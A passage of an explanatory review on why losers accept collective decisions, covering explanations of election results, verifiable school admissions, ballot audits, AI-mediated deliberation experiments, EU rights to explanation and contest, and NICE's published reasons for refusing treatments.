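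In the six elections, the researchers used two sets of ballots twice, each time with a different winner. Explanations raised acceptance at least slightly whichever winner they picked. The human reasons sometimes cited measures on which the winner did not come first. So some of the gain came from hearing a case for the announced winner, when a case could also be made for the other. Comparisons between elections are uncertain because only about 26 people saw each combination of election and explanation. The researchers also removed participants who said they were satisfied that their favourite had lost, which may have excluded the people most willing to accept a loss.

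### Enough evidence that an option had to lose

Supporters of a losing option might care less about the winner's merits than about why their option lost. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026), in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, point out that other methods explain why an option won, not why another lost. They look for the smallest part of the voting record that rules an option out, whatever the rest contains. They do this for six rules that compare options in pairs. The points rule is one of them because an option's points equal the number of times a voter prefers it to a rival.

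In the nine-ballot example, knowing that five people put A last is enough to show that A loses. The other four can give A at most 8 of the 27 points, so B and C share at least 19, and one of them must have at least 10. This is true however those five people ranked B and C. If the group counted head-to-head wins instead, it would be enough to know that A lost to both B and C, because whichever of those two won the remaining contest would finish ahead of A.

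This kind of explanation is short and easy to check, and reveals little about how individuals voted. It doesn't show that B rather than C deserved to win, and it won't persuade someone who thinks first places should decide. Contet and colleagues offer mathematics and algorithms, not an experiment, but their method gives a group of losing voters the same kind of reason as the causal letters in the German study, which people rated as fairer.

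### Checking a school place

All these explanations start from the ballots, so they are only as reliable as the ballots. In school admissions, families usually can't see other children's choices or scores, although their own child's place depends on them.

Hakimov and Raghavan (2026), in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, separate two doubts that a family might have: whether the office worked out their child's place correctly (the *verifiability problem*), and whether it used the promised procedure at all (the *transparency problem*).

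A common procedure is *deferred acceptance*. Every student applies to her first choice. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest scores, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists. The schools compare them with the students they already hold, and may drop some of those students to make room. When there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final.

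After that, the office can publish each school's *cutoff*, the lowest score that was enough for a place. Suppose a student listed three schools in this order:

| School | Her score there | Published cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| North | 71 | 75 |
| East | 64 | 60 |
| South | 80 | 0 (seats left over) |

The student should get the first school on her list whose cutoff she reaches, which is East. If the office sends her to South, she knows, without seeing anyone else's file, that something went wrong.

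The cutoffs have to be public. Suppose officials give her seat at East to a friend's child who scored 40. If they could tell each family a different cutoff, they might tell her it was 65 and tell the friend it was 40. A single published cutoff would contradict what one of the families knows, because it would have to be above 64 to exclude her and no higher than 40 to admit the friend's child. But the friend has no reason to complain, so if the officials publish 65, someone independent would have to compare the admitted children's scores with the cutoff.

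Hakimov and Raghavan's other remedy is to have students name one school at a time and learn each result before naming the next, instead of submitting a whole list. If North rejects a student and East then accepts her, she knows from experience that she got the best school open to her.

Each remedy solves the verifiability problem, and the two together provably solve the transparency problem as well. In a seminar abstract, Hakimov says this means a corrupt organiser cannot switch the procedure or give out false information without some student being able to detect it. One likely reason the combination works is that officials who learn one choice at a time have to answer each family before they know the next choices, so they cannot search everybody's complete lists for false cutoffs that fit all of them.

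The researchers then tested in a laboratory how well participants in different versions of deferred acceptance could use this information to verify their own placements. The results strongly supported both remedies. The experiment did not measure whether a student who missed North would accept her place at East.

Reserved seats make checking harder. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) deals with schools that keep some seats for particular groups, such as pupils from certain middle schools, and publish separate cutoffs for open and reserved seats. Suppose three pupils come from the same middle school. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked get reserved seats, while the one in between gets an open seat. Each may have the right school, but the pattern looks arbitrary, and families can't easily work out which cutoff applies to them. The proposed solution is to fill the seats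 by rules that let a student confirm her place from the cutoffs, her own list of schools and her knowledge of the rules. So whether families can check a result can depend on the rule itself as well as on what the office publishes.

### Checking a count

An election office can't publish each person's ballot under their name, so voters need another way to check the total. In the parking vote, the town reported 600 votes for the fee and 400 against. If the town used paper ballots, it can hold a *risk-limiting audit*, which checks a random sample of them and ends in a full hand count if the sample isn't convincing evidence for the reported result.

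One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. The reported result was 60 to 40 and a tie would be 50 to 50. Each sampled ballot for the fee therefore multiplies the score by 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2, and each ballot against it multiplies the score by 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. If the vote had really been a tie, the score would stay at 1 on average, and the chance of its ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. If the resident's side had really won, the chance would be even smaller. The auditors can therefore confirm the result once the score reaches 20. If they draw 150 ballots and find 90 for the fee and 60 against, the score is:

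1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5

If the count were 510 to 490, the multipliers would be 1.02 and 0.98 and the auditors would need about 15,000 draws, so counting all 1,000 ballots by hand would be quicker.

*Verifiable voting* systems let voters help check the result, even in online votes that leave no paper. Each voter gets a coded receipt and can look it up on a public list, and the organisers publish a mathematical proof that the total matches the coded votes. The receipt must not reveal the vote. Otherwise, people could sell their votes and employers could demand to see them.

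Only a few voters have to look. To turn 600–400 into a defeat for the fee, a cheat would have to change at least 101 ballots. If each voter has a 2% chance of checking, the chance that at least one of those 101 notices is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰¹ ≈ 87%

An audit is less certain to make losers trust the result more. The low fairness ratings from losers in Ehrendingen suggest that there is plenty of distrust for an audit to reduce. But in de Fine Licht's experiment, people's impression of openness came mostly from what others told them, so an audit that losers hear about only from the winning side may do little. An audit also can't change the fact that they lost. In the Swedish experiments, a rise in perceived fairness went with a rise in acceptance about two-fifths as large. If audits worked the same way, one that raised perceived fairness by 20 points out of 100 would raise acceptance by about 8 points.

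A better test would use a real vote and tell a randomly chosen group of the losers about the audit. It would also need a version in which the audit finds an error, because if the report reassures people whatever the audit finds, it is no better than the town's letter.

### Rules for dividing a budget

When a town lets residents vote on how to spend money, it usually funds the most popular projects first. This "greedy" rule is easy to check. A resident whose project got 100 votes can look at the results and see that it ranked too low to be funded.

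The Method of Equal Shares is harder to follow. Suppose 1,000 residents vote on how to spend 50,000 francs, so each has 50 francs for projects they support. A project that costs 6,000 francs and has 100 supporters must fail because they have only 5,000 francs between them, and the town could explain this in one line of a letter. If the project costs 4,000 francs, its supporters have enough at the start, but the result depends on how much of their money has already gone to other projects. To explain the result, the town would have to list those projects and what each supporter paid towards them.

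The students in Zurich nevertheless rated Equal Shares as fairer than the greedy rule, so people seem to care how a rule divides the money as well as how easy it is to follow. People may still be less likely to choose a rule that is hard to follow, as seemed to happen in the experiment on Maximal Partial Consensus. The cereal experiment suggests that explaining the result would help most with rules like these, which can pick winners that plurality voting would not.

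## When AI gathers a group's views and reports the result

A ballot records very little of what a voter thinks. The resident in the parking vote could choose to abolish the fee, but she could not add that she works nights and has no bus home. Software can now interview thousands of people, predict how each would vote and summarise their reasons, so a town could announce what its residents want without holding a vote. The losing side would then have to trust the software's interpretation of what people said as well as the count.

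Fulay and colleagues built a system meant to make such losses easier to accept. An AI interviewer first talks with each person for about 45 minutes about their childhood, their job and the policies in question. It follows a fixed list of questions and adds its own follow-ups. It completed more than 90 interviews in two days.

A language model then reads each transcript and estimates, from 0 to 100, how strongly that person would support a proposal. It also picks out two passages, giving personal experiences priority over opinions because earlier research found that hearing about experiences helps people respect their opponents.

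The system shows each interviewee as a figure on a map. Interviewees further to the right support the proposal more, those higher up have more relevant experiences, and a dashed line marks the average support. Clicking on a figure opens a short biography, parts of the transcript and recordings of the person speaking. Each user has to open three profiles, one from each third of the support scale, rate how connected they feel to each person and guess how that person would vote. Interviewees can also find themselves on the map and correct the prediction about them.

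### The 2026 experiment

The 181 American participants, a politically mixed group, voted on three proposals:

- Employers should use race and gender in hiring decisions to combat inequality.
- The federal minimum wage should rise to $30 an hour.
- Companies should strongly prioritise domestic applicants over foreign ones.

After each vote, a screen announced the majority's decision with a brief justification, and the decision always went against the participant's own vote. The researchers compared four groups. One group of 42 had the interview and saw the map, 48 had only the interview, 44 saw only the map, and 47 had neither.

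Participants then answered several questions on each subject, and the researchers combined the answers into scores measured in standard deviations. An effect of 0.71 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above about three-quarters of it. The table shows the researchers' regression estimates of the difference between each group and the people who had neither feature.

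| | Interview only | Map only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the decisions | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Trusted the process | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Willing to abide by the decisions | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Felt heard | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

Among people who had not been interviewed, the map had large effects on understanding and trust (both p < .001). Its effect on willingness to abide was about half as large and less certain (p = .06). The researchers report 90% intervals. The usual 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.70, just including zero.

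The map left people's support for the policies about the same (an effect of 0.10, p = .32), so any extra acceptance came from people who still disagreed, as *losers' consent* requires. Participants who saw the map were somewhat more likely to say that their views had shifted (0.32, p = .08), but people's reports about themselves can be wrong.

They also respected the other participants more and found them more rational (both 0.58), but were no more curious about them or willing to interact with them.

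### Why interviewed people gained less from the map

The headline effects of the map apply only to people who were not interviewed. The regression describes trust, compared with the group that had neither feature, as:

0.19 × interview + 0.71 × map − 0.53 × interview × map

Each feature counts as 1 if a person had it and 0 if not. For people without an interview, the last term is zero, so the map adds 0.71. For interviewees, it adds only 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18, which is too small to distinguish from no effect in groups of this size. The map's effect on willingness to abide was also smaller for interviewees, at 0.34 − 0.23 = 0.11, but the 0.23 reduction could easily be chance.

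The larger figure would be the better guide for a town that used the system to interview a few hundred residents and showed the map to everyone else, while the smaller figure would be better if the town interviewed everyone.

Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so reacted more negatively when decisions went against them. That fits the earlier finding that people can resent being given a say but little influence. But decisions also went against the interviewees who never saw the map, and they trusted the process slightly more than people who had neither the interview nor the map, so feeling invested doesn't seem to reduce trust by itself.

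Another possibility is that interviewees could check the system's work. The model placed people on the side they voted for 82% of the time. If its mistakes on the three proposals were unrelated, about 45% of interviewees (1 − 0.82³) would have seen themselves placed on the wrong side at least once. They could correct the error, but they might also have wondered how many other people the model had misplaced.

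The interviewees may also have differed from the other two groups from the start. The researchers invited them back a week after their interviews and recruited new people for the other groups, using the same criteria. People who return for a second session may differ from those who sign up for a single session, so comparing interviewed participants with the others gives weaker evidence than comparing people with and without the map.

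### What the losers wanted to know

The researchers later spoke to 22 participants. Those who had not seen the map called the process a "black box", and one suspected it was "rigged". They wanted to know who had voted which way, how their own answers had affected the result, and what the other side had argued. One wanted a "trustworthy seal of approval" from an outsider.

Even after seeing the map, one person asked for a sentence or two on why a proposal had failed, and another wanted to vote again after hearing the others. Some doubted that anyone had looked at their profile and suggested guaranteeing each profile a minimum number of viewers.

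Some participants accepted a majority as reason enough, since that is how voting works, but others did not. One wanted a defence of the policy itself and complained that "the majority of people supported this" was no reason because it didn't show whether the policy was good for business.

One participant said she would respect the result but also wanted to be able to protest and write letters to try to overturn it.

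### Did justification matter more than agreement?

From these conversations, Fulay and colleagues conclude that people's willingness to abide by a decision depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it felt justified and transparent. The experiment can't test this because none of its participants got the decision they wanted. In the Swedish experiments, where some participants did, the outcome mattered much more than the procedure.

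The interviews also give mixed evidence. One participant said that if a decision had gone her way, "they must have listened", but that she would not have felt heard if it had failed.

The researchers also measured only what people said they would do. The decision about the federal minimum wage was invented, so there was no compliance to observe. The map's effect on stated willingness depended on the wording. The map raised agreement with "I would be willing to abide by the specific proposal decisions" by 0.88 points in the raw answers, most of which were on seven-point scales. For the statement closest to losers' consent, that participants would still adhere to decisions they disagreed with, the effect was only 0.14 points (p = .70 after a correction for testing several questions).

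The experiment also does not show which part of the map helped. People who saw it got the spread of opinion, the recordings, the biographies and the questions about other people's views together. They listened to recordings for an average of six minutes, but those who listened longer did not trust the process noticeably more. The comparison group got almost nothing, so a vote count and a paragraph of reasons might have done as well and been much easier to provide, as reasons alone did for the closed school conference in Sweden.

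A better test would include winners, as well as a group that saw only the count and the reasons.

### Real voices and a fixed result

The recordings were real, but the researchers made up the results. They had to show every participant a map that matched a defeat, so they chose which profiles to include. They could have changed the predicted scores instead, but worried that people would notice if someone who argued passionately for a higher wage appeared as an opponent.

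Suppose ten interviewees have support scores of 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 80, 90, 90 and 90. Their average is 58, so the proposal looks popular. If a map shows only the people at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 and one of those at 90, the average falls to about 42 and the proposal looks unpopular. Everyone on the map is real, with an accurate score and an authentic recording. The map is misleading because it leaves out four supporters, and a user can't see that they are missing.

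The actual maps worked the same way. For the minimum wage, average support was 63 on the map shown to opponents and 41 on the map shown to supporters. Supporters of the higher wage therefore saw a crowd that leaned against them, although 23 of the 38 interviewees whose experiences were relevant enough for a featured profile were strongly on their side, with scores in the top third.

One participant correctly suspected that the percentages "were not real" but dropped the suspicion after finding a recording of their own voice on the map. The recording showed that the system had included one genuine interview, but it did not show whom the system had left out.

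The map also made people more confident that they understood how the decisions had come about, when in fact the software had reversed their own vote. The map should not have raised trust, because it was not evidence of an honest process.

Researchers need to assign results artificially to study their effects, but a town could use the same method to win acceptance for a decision it had already made. An outsider could detect this by comparing the displayed profiles with the full set. Alternatively, the town could commit to showing every profile or a random sample drawn in public.

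### Software that writes the group's position

AI can also look for a position that the group can share, which would leave fewer people on the losing side. The best-known system is the *Habermas Machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Researchers at Google DeepMind presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a group write down their opinions on an issue. One language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second predicts how much the members would endorse each one. The group then criticises a draft, and the system revises it.

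The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that they chose the AI statement in 56% of cases. AI-mediated discussions reduced disagreement, but unmediated ones did not. The AI statements presented the majority's position better than the human ones did, but did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's.

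These results provide little evidence about losers' consent, because people rated a text and nobody had to live with a decision based on it. Members who still disagreed might find it harder to accept a statement that begins with "we believe" than a vote that records their opposition.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews objections of this kind. Volpe argues that a machine built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion, not as its goal. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimise already assumes a view of what deliberation is for.

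*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by the machine's developers, answers part of this. It explains that common ground can also be an agreed account of a disagreement, such as "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The group can then vote on Y. This would be more useful to the parking resident than a consensus she didn't share, because the statement would record her objection and she could check whether it was accurate.

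### Feeling included

People can like an AI mediator without getting much from it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people, in groups of three, chat online for five minutes per round about how to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities. In the larger of the two experiments (675 participants), each group had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that asked questions when, for example, the group agreed too quickly. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final donation.

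Neither AI facilitator significantly increased agreement, but most groups largely agreed anyway, so there was little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having one. Many said it made sure everybody was heard, but the chat records don't support this. Groups sent about 15 messages per round without a facilitator and about 14 with one. The variance in the number of messages between members, which would be zero if everyone wrote equally often, was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the questioner.

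Message counts may not show whether members feel heard. A quiet member whose only suggestion appears in the summary has some reason to feel heard, even if she wrote no more than before.

The AI also changed where the money went. Groups gave 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women with the questioning AI than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. This analysis was exploratory, but both differences (p < 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for testing nine charities under two facilitators.

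The transcripts suggest that the AI facilitator caused the shift by restating all the proposals. If two members want to give a charity 40% and the third wants to give it 10%, restating them all can make the 10% seem as well supported as the 40%. This can happen without any instruction to favour a charity. A single group couldn't have noticed the shift, because it couldn't know what it would have decided without the AI. Participants still reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the shift occurred.

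An AI can also make people in the minority feel worse when it speaks for them. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) summarises an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of four, where three senior members formed the majority and one junior member disagreed. In some groups an AI made its own arguments against the majority, and in others it passed on the junior member's views. The groups decided as the seniors wanted in about 80% of cases, whatever the AI did.

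Counterarguments from the AI improved the atmosphere. When the AI passed on junior members' views, those members took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because senior members discounted messages that seemed to come from a machine. The map by Fulay and colleagues may avoid this problem, since people hear the actual voice of the person who disagrees. Their participants said the recordings made others seem like real people.

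### What summaries and predictions get wrong

Whether people should accept an AI mediator's report depends partly on its accuracy, and errors are most serious when they affect the losing side. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested several language models' summaries of 3,000 written opinions, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. The summaries tended to leave out or play down minority views. They also changed with the order in which the models received the opinions, which should make no difference.

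Organisers can check for the second fault by shuffling the opinions and running the summary again. If an argument appears in only one version, its inclusion was partly luck. The first fault is harder to see from the summary alone. Somebody has to read a sample of the original opinions and look for missing views, and the people whose views were left out are well placed to do it.

Predicted votes raise a similar problem. Suppose the town had predicted the parking vote from interviews with all 1,000 voters, 600 of whom wanted to keep the fee. A model that was right 82% of the time would misread 180 people. If it made mistakes equally often on both sides, it would misread 108 supporters of the fee and 72 opponents, and report:

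600 − 108 + 72 = 564 votes for the fee

The right side would still win. But if 156 of the mistakes concerned supporters and only 24 concerned opponents, the report would be:

600 − 156 + 24 = 468

The town would then abolish the fee against the wishes of a clear majority, even though the model's overall accuracy was the same. Models newer than the one in the experiment may make fewer mistakes, but an accuracy figure alone doesn't show which side the mistakes favor. A town could find out by asking a random sample of interviewees to vote as well.

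*Habermolt* (2026) describes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. The argument for them is that systems like the Habermas Machine save work for the mediator, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Representatives could let busy people take part, but someone who lost could also complain that hers had misunderstood her or argued badly. To check this, she would need a record of what it said in her name.

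### Whether people would take part at all

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for pay. A town has to rely on volunteers, and some may stay away when they hear that AI is involved. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested this on 1,850 people representative of the German population. Each read descriptions of six tasks in an online discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or selecting participants, with three tasks randomly assigned to AI and three to humans.

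When humans did the task, 47.4% of answers showed a willingness to take part, compared with 40.0% when AI did it, a loss of about one in six potential volunteers (7.4 / 47.4). The share who expected a good discussion fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. Among those who had shown no interest at least once, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as the reason and 13% said they preferred dealing with people.

The sixth of people who stay away differ from the rest in their views of AI. The penalty was larger for people who saw greater risks in AI and smaller for those who saw benefits or attributed human qualities to it. On the seven-point scale of willingness, the average penalty was 0.30 points, and each extra point of perceived risk added about 0.13. The penalty would be about 0.56 for someone two points above the average on perceived risk and almost zero for someone two points below it. General attitudes to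 technology made no difference.

A discussion run by AI could therefore attract people who already like AI, who would then report that they liked the process. On a topic like automated welfare decisions, the result would also be biased, and people who stayed away would have good reason to reject it.

The German respondents had only read about AI, and experience may make people less wary. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a research project by a team that includes Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker, showed people heated online conversations followed by a facilitator's intervention. The same text was labeled as coming from either AI or a human, and people rated the facilitator as less warm and less competent when the label said AI. Those who had been exposed to an AI facilitator were much less averse to it than those who had not.

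This could partly explain why participants in the charity experiment liked their facilitators while many Germans wanted to avoid them. Parisi and colleagues warn that the appeal may also come from novelty, which would wear off. Even if the appeal lasts, a good experience can only persuade people who take part.

Support for AI in politics also looks weaker in elections than in surveys. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of respondents approved of a system that gave AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. AI candidates in several countries have drawn media attention but few votes. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" lost support from one election to the next and received only 516 votes in 2022. The comparison is rough, because voters often ignore outsiders of any kind, and someone who would give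 AI a quarter of the weight in decisions may not want it as mayor.

Participants in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues made a similar distinction. They were comfortable with AI collecting and combining views, but not with it making the final decision, especially when the stakes were high. Many Germans objected even to AI that only summarised contributions. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues designed an experiment that can separate some of these uses (*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*). In spring 2026, about 400 Finnish university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The researchers independently varied whether AI helped the students learn about the topic and whether it helped to combine their views. Afterwards, they asked the students how much they trusted the process and what they thought of the result.

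## Duties to explain, rights to contest, and misplaced acceptance

In the European Union, the resident whose parking discount application the software refused may have a legal right to an explanation and to have a human review her case. Most of the experiments asked whether people felt better about a decision after an explanation, while European courts and lawmakers have mostly asked whether the explanation lets a person check and challenge the decision. An explanation can make people feel better about a decision without helping them challenge it, or the reverse.

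### What European law gives a refused applicant

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions if a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the organisation must let the person get a human to intervene, state her view and contest the decision. A town would probably rely on the third, which requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards, so a resident's options depend on how her country wrote that law.

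Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated check rated her as not creditworthy. The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency says its method is a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

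The ruling fits the experiments fairly well. British consumers who saw the exact lending rule became worse at spotting wrongful refusals, and Germans rated counterfactual reasons almost as highly as causal ones. But the agency still chooses which counterfactual to give.

The word "solely" also weakens Article 22. If an official reviews the software's recommendation and then decides, the case can fall outside the article. The Court narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

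Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that humans make on the basis of an AI system's output. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the system is one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring or access to essential services, and the decision has significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A parking discount may not qualify as an essential service. Software that only compares a person's income with a fixed limit may not count as AI, which the Act defines as a system that infers how to produce its outputs.

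Article 86 doesn't give her a right to have the decision changed. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must at least let people challenge decisions effectively.

The right to an explanation under the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left that date unchanged but postponed the rules on which Annex III systems count as high-risk, and the duties of the organisations that build and use them, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, *Article 86*, the right appears in a section on remedies, outside the postponed part.

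A refused applicant could argue that she can claim an explanation now because the system is on the list. An authority could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the rules that define the term apply. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when those rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly, and gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. On a plain reading, a town that bought its software this year might not have to explain its decisions under Article 86 until then, although the GDPR would still apply.

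The resident might also have trouble finding somebody to complain to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), only a few countries had told the Commission by the summer of 2026 which office would be the contact point for supervising the Act.

### An election that anyone can check

The German Constitutional Court set a more demanding standard for elections in March 2009. About two million Germans had used voting computers in the 2005 federal election. The machines stored votes only electronically, so neither voters nor election officials could confirm that the totals matched what people had entered. The Court ruled that every citizen must be able to check the essential steps of the vote and the count reliably and without expert knowledge, and that official tests of sample machines could not replace this check.

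Nobody had shown that the machines made mistakes or that anyone had tampered with them, so the election result stood. The Court faulted a procedure that may have counted every vote correctly and that most voters had accepted. It judged the procedure by whether people could check the result if they wanted to.

The ruling left room for electronic voting if voters can check it, for example through a paper record. Systems that give each voter a coded receipt might fail this standard, because few voters could follow the mathematical proof behind the total. A hand count of paper ballots easily meets it, because anyone who can count can check the result by watching.

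Applying the standard to every public decision would rule out many of them, because hardly anyone could check a machine-learning model or a medical cost estimate without expert help. Being stricter about elections makes sense because they decide who appoints the experts.

### Publishing the grounds for refusing a medicine

Health services have long experience of explaining refusals that most people can't check, because they regularly turn down treatments that would help some patients. In the 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed four conditions under which people who disagree about priorities could still consider the decisions fair. Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, summarises them:

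- *Publicity*: the decider publishes its decisions and the grounds for them.
- *Relevance*: fair-minded people would agree that these grounds are relevant.
- *Appeal and revision*: people can challenge decisions and have them revised.
- *Enforcement*: somebody makes sure that the decider meets the other conditions.

The publicity condition requires *rationale transparency*. Daniels defends it on moral grounds: "There must be no secrets where justice is involved". He thinks people should not be expected to accept decisions about their wellbeing without knowing the reasons. His argument concerns what a decider may fairly ask of people, so it would hold even if publishing reasons made nobody more accepting.

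The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, adopted the four conditions in its guidelines. It compares the cost of a treatment with the *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs) it adds, where one QALY is a year in full health. If a new drug costs £10,000 more than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY, it costs £20,000 per QALY. When Charlton studied its methods, NICE applied different limits to different kinds of treatment:

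| Treatment | Cost per QALY that NICE could accept |
|---|---|
| Most treatments | £20,000 to £30,000 |
| Life-extending drugs for patients with less than two years to live | About £50,000 |
| Treatments for very rare diseases | £100,000, or up to £300,000 if the benefit is very large |

NICE has changed some of its rules since then. At the time, anyone could have used the table to work out how NICE treated different groups of patients. But the statement of principles NICE published in 2020 omitted most of it. It gave the £20,000 figure, mentioned that a "different" threshold applied to very rare diseases, and left out the rule for dying patients. NICE had described these limits in its technical manuals, but Charlton argues that the documents were incomplete even when read together and were hard for outsiders to use.

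Compared with the previous edition in 2008, the share of the text about procedure rose from 15% to 45%, while the share about the substantive grounds for decisions fell from 50% to 32%. Readers could therefore learn more about how NICE decided and less about why. Charlton concludes that NICE did not meet its own standard of a fair decision-maker.

NICE rejected a weight-loss tablet at an estimated £23,750 per QALY, within the usual range, because very many people might take it and the true cost was uncertain. It accepted pertuzumab, a breast cancer drug, under the rule for dying patients, although these patients were expected to live longer than the rule allowed. The committee explained why it treated this as a special case, but the drug's cost per QALY was commercially confidential. A patient who wanted the weight-loss tablet could therefore read the reasons for both decisions but could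 not compare the costs per QALY.

Charlton compared documents and did not ask patients what they thought, so this evidence doesn't show whether publicity makes refusals easier to accept. It does show that a decider can sincerely commit to giving reasons and still leave out some of the most important ones.

### Whether an appeal changes acceptance

The resident also needs somebody who can act on her objection. *Contestability* is a usable way to challenge a decision and have it changed, so a complaints address that nobody checks doesn't count. In the loan experiment by Yurrita Semperena and colleagues, the chance to contest a decision made it seem fairer, and American job seekers preferred hiring systems that offered an appeal.

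But a hearing that cannot change the decision can also raise fairness ratings. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students received a target for a work task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, too late to change the target, still rated it fairer than those who had no say. A town could get part of the benefit of an appeal from a hearing that never changes a decision. The benefit might not last, since people can resent having a say once they realise it has little influence.

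To contest a decision, people also have to know what to ask. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, gave 24 people without technical knowledge half an hour to question a researcher about a public system before voting on whether to adopt it. One group considered a program that predicts job seekers' chances of finding work, which was developed for Austria's employment agency and put on hold in 2021 because of privacy objections. The other considered a wristband that detects falls among older people. Participants who thought the system was risky mostly wanted to know why anyone would introduce it and what effects it would have. Those who saw little risk asked more about how it worked.

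After receiving answers, participants tended to feel more confident in their decision, but some sensed that their understanding was incomplete and could not say what was missing. These participants would find it hard to write an appeal. *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI* (Schmude, 2025) describes a related study with 30 participants. People liked being able to talk through an explanation, while those given only text had trouble remembering and applying it. So an official who can answer questions may help a refused applicant more than a longer letter. Neither study tested whether the chance to appeal makes a decision seem fairer.

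Most people who have a right to appeal will never use it. Suppose the discount software refuses 1,000 applications and 100 of these refusals are wrong. If only 5% of the wrongly refused people appeal and all of them succeed, the town corrects five mistakes and leaves 95. But suppose one fault in the software caused all 100 mistakes. The chance that at least one of the 100 people appeals is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

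One successful appeal could lead to a correction for everyone if the official asks whether others had the same problem. The German ruling on voting computers, which began with complaints by two citizens, shows that a right can have wide effects even when very few people use it.

It is less clear whether a rarely used right makes people more accepting. The American job seekers valued an appeal before anybody had rejected them, so a right can influence people who never use it. They may see it as insurance, or as a sign that the employer means well. But the researchers told them only that an appeal existed, not how many people used it or won. Telling them that two people in a thousand appeal, and usually lose, might remove the effect. A low number of appeals is also poor evidence that people are content, since they may not know about the right or may think appealing is hopeless.

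### How a decider can win acceptance without deserving it

Officials often treat acceptance as proof that a procedure works. The argument against this has four steps:

1. People who can't inspect a decision judge it largely by cues, such as a statement that the process was open.
2. A decider can produce many of these cues without the quality they suggest. A bare reference to "regulations" made refusals seem fairer to Germans, and a map of preselected profiles raised trust in results that researchers had made up.
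3. A decider can therefore win acceptance without deserving it.
4. A decider whose success is measured by acceptance will tend to win it in the cheapest way, and an empty sentence is cheaper than a fair procedure.

If all this is right, acceptance is a poor target for anyone designing a procedure, because working towards it rewards good appearances.

The evidence supports the first two steps well. Support for the third is weaker, because the German experiment measured fairness, not acceptance, and in the Swedish experiments a rise in perceived fairness produced a rise in acceptance less than half as large. The map's effect on people's willingness to abide by the decisions was also uncertain. So the experiments show that unearned acceptance is possible, but not that officials could get much of it. None of them tested the fourth step, which is a plausible guess about how officials respond to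 incentives.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that an authority that discloses an algorithm's technical details may seem willing to share power, but gives up little if everybody knows that the public can't evaluate them. Pamuk considers it dangerous to cultivate trust this way unless institutions let people find out whether the trust is justified.

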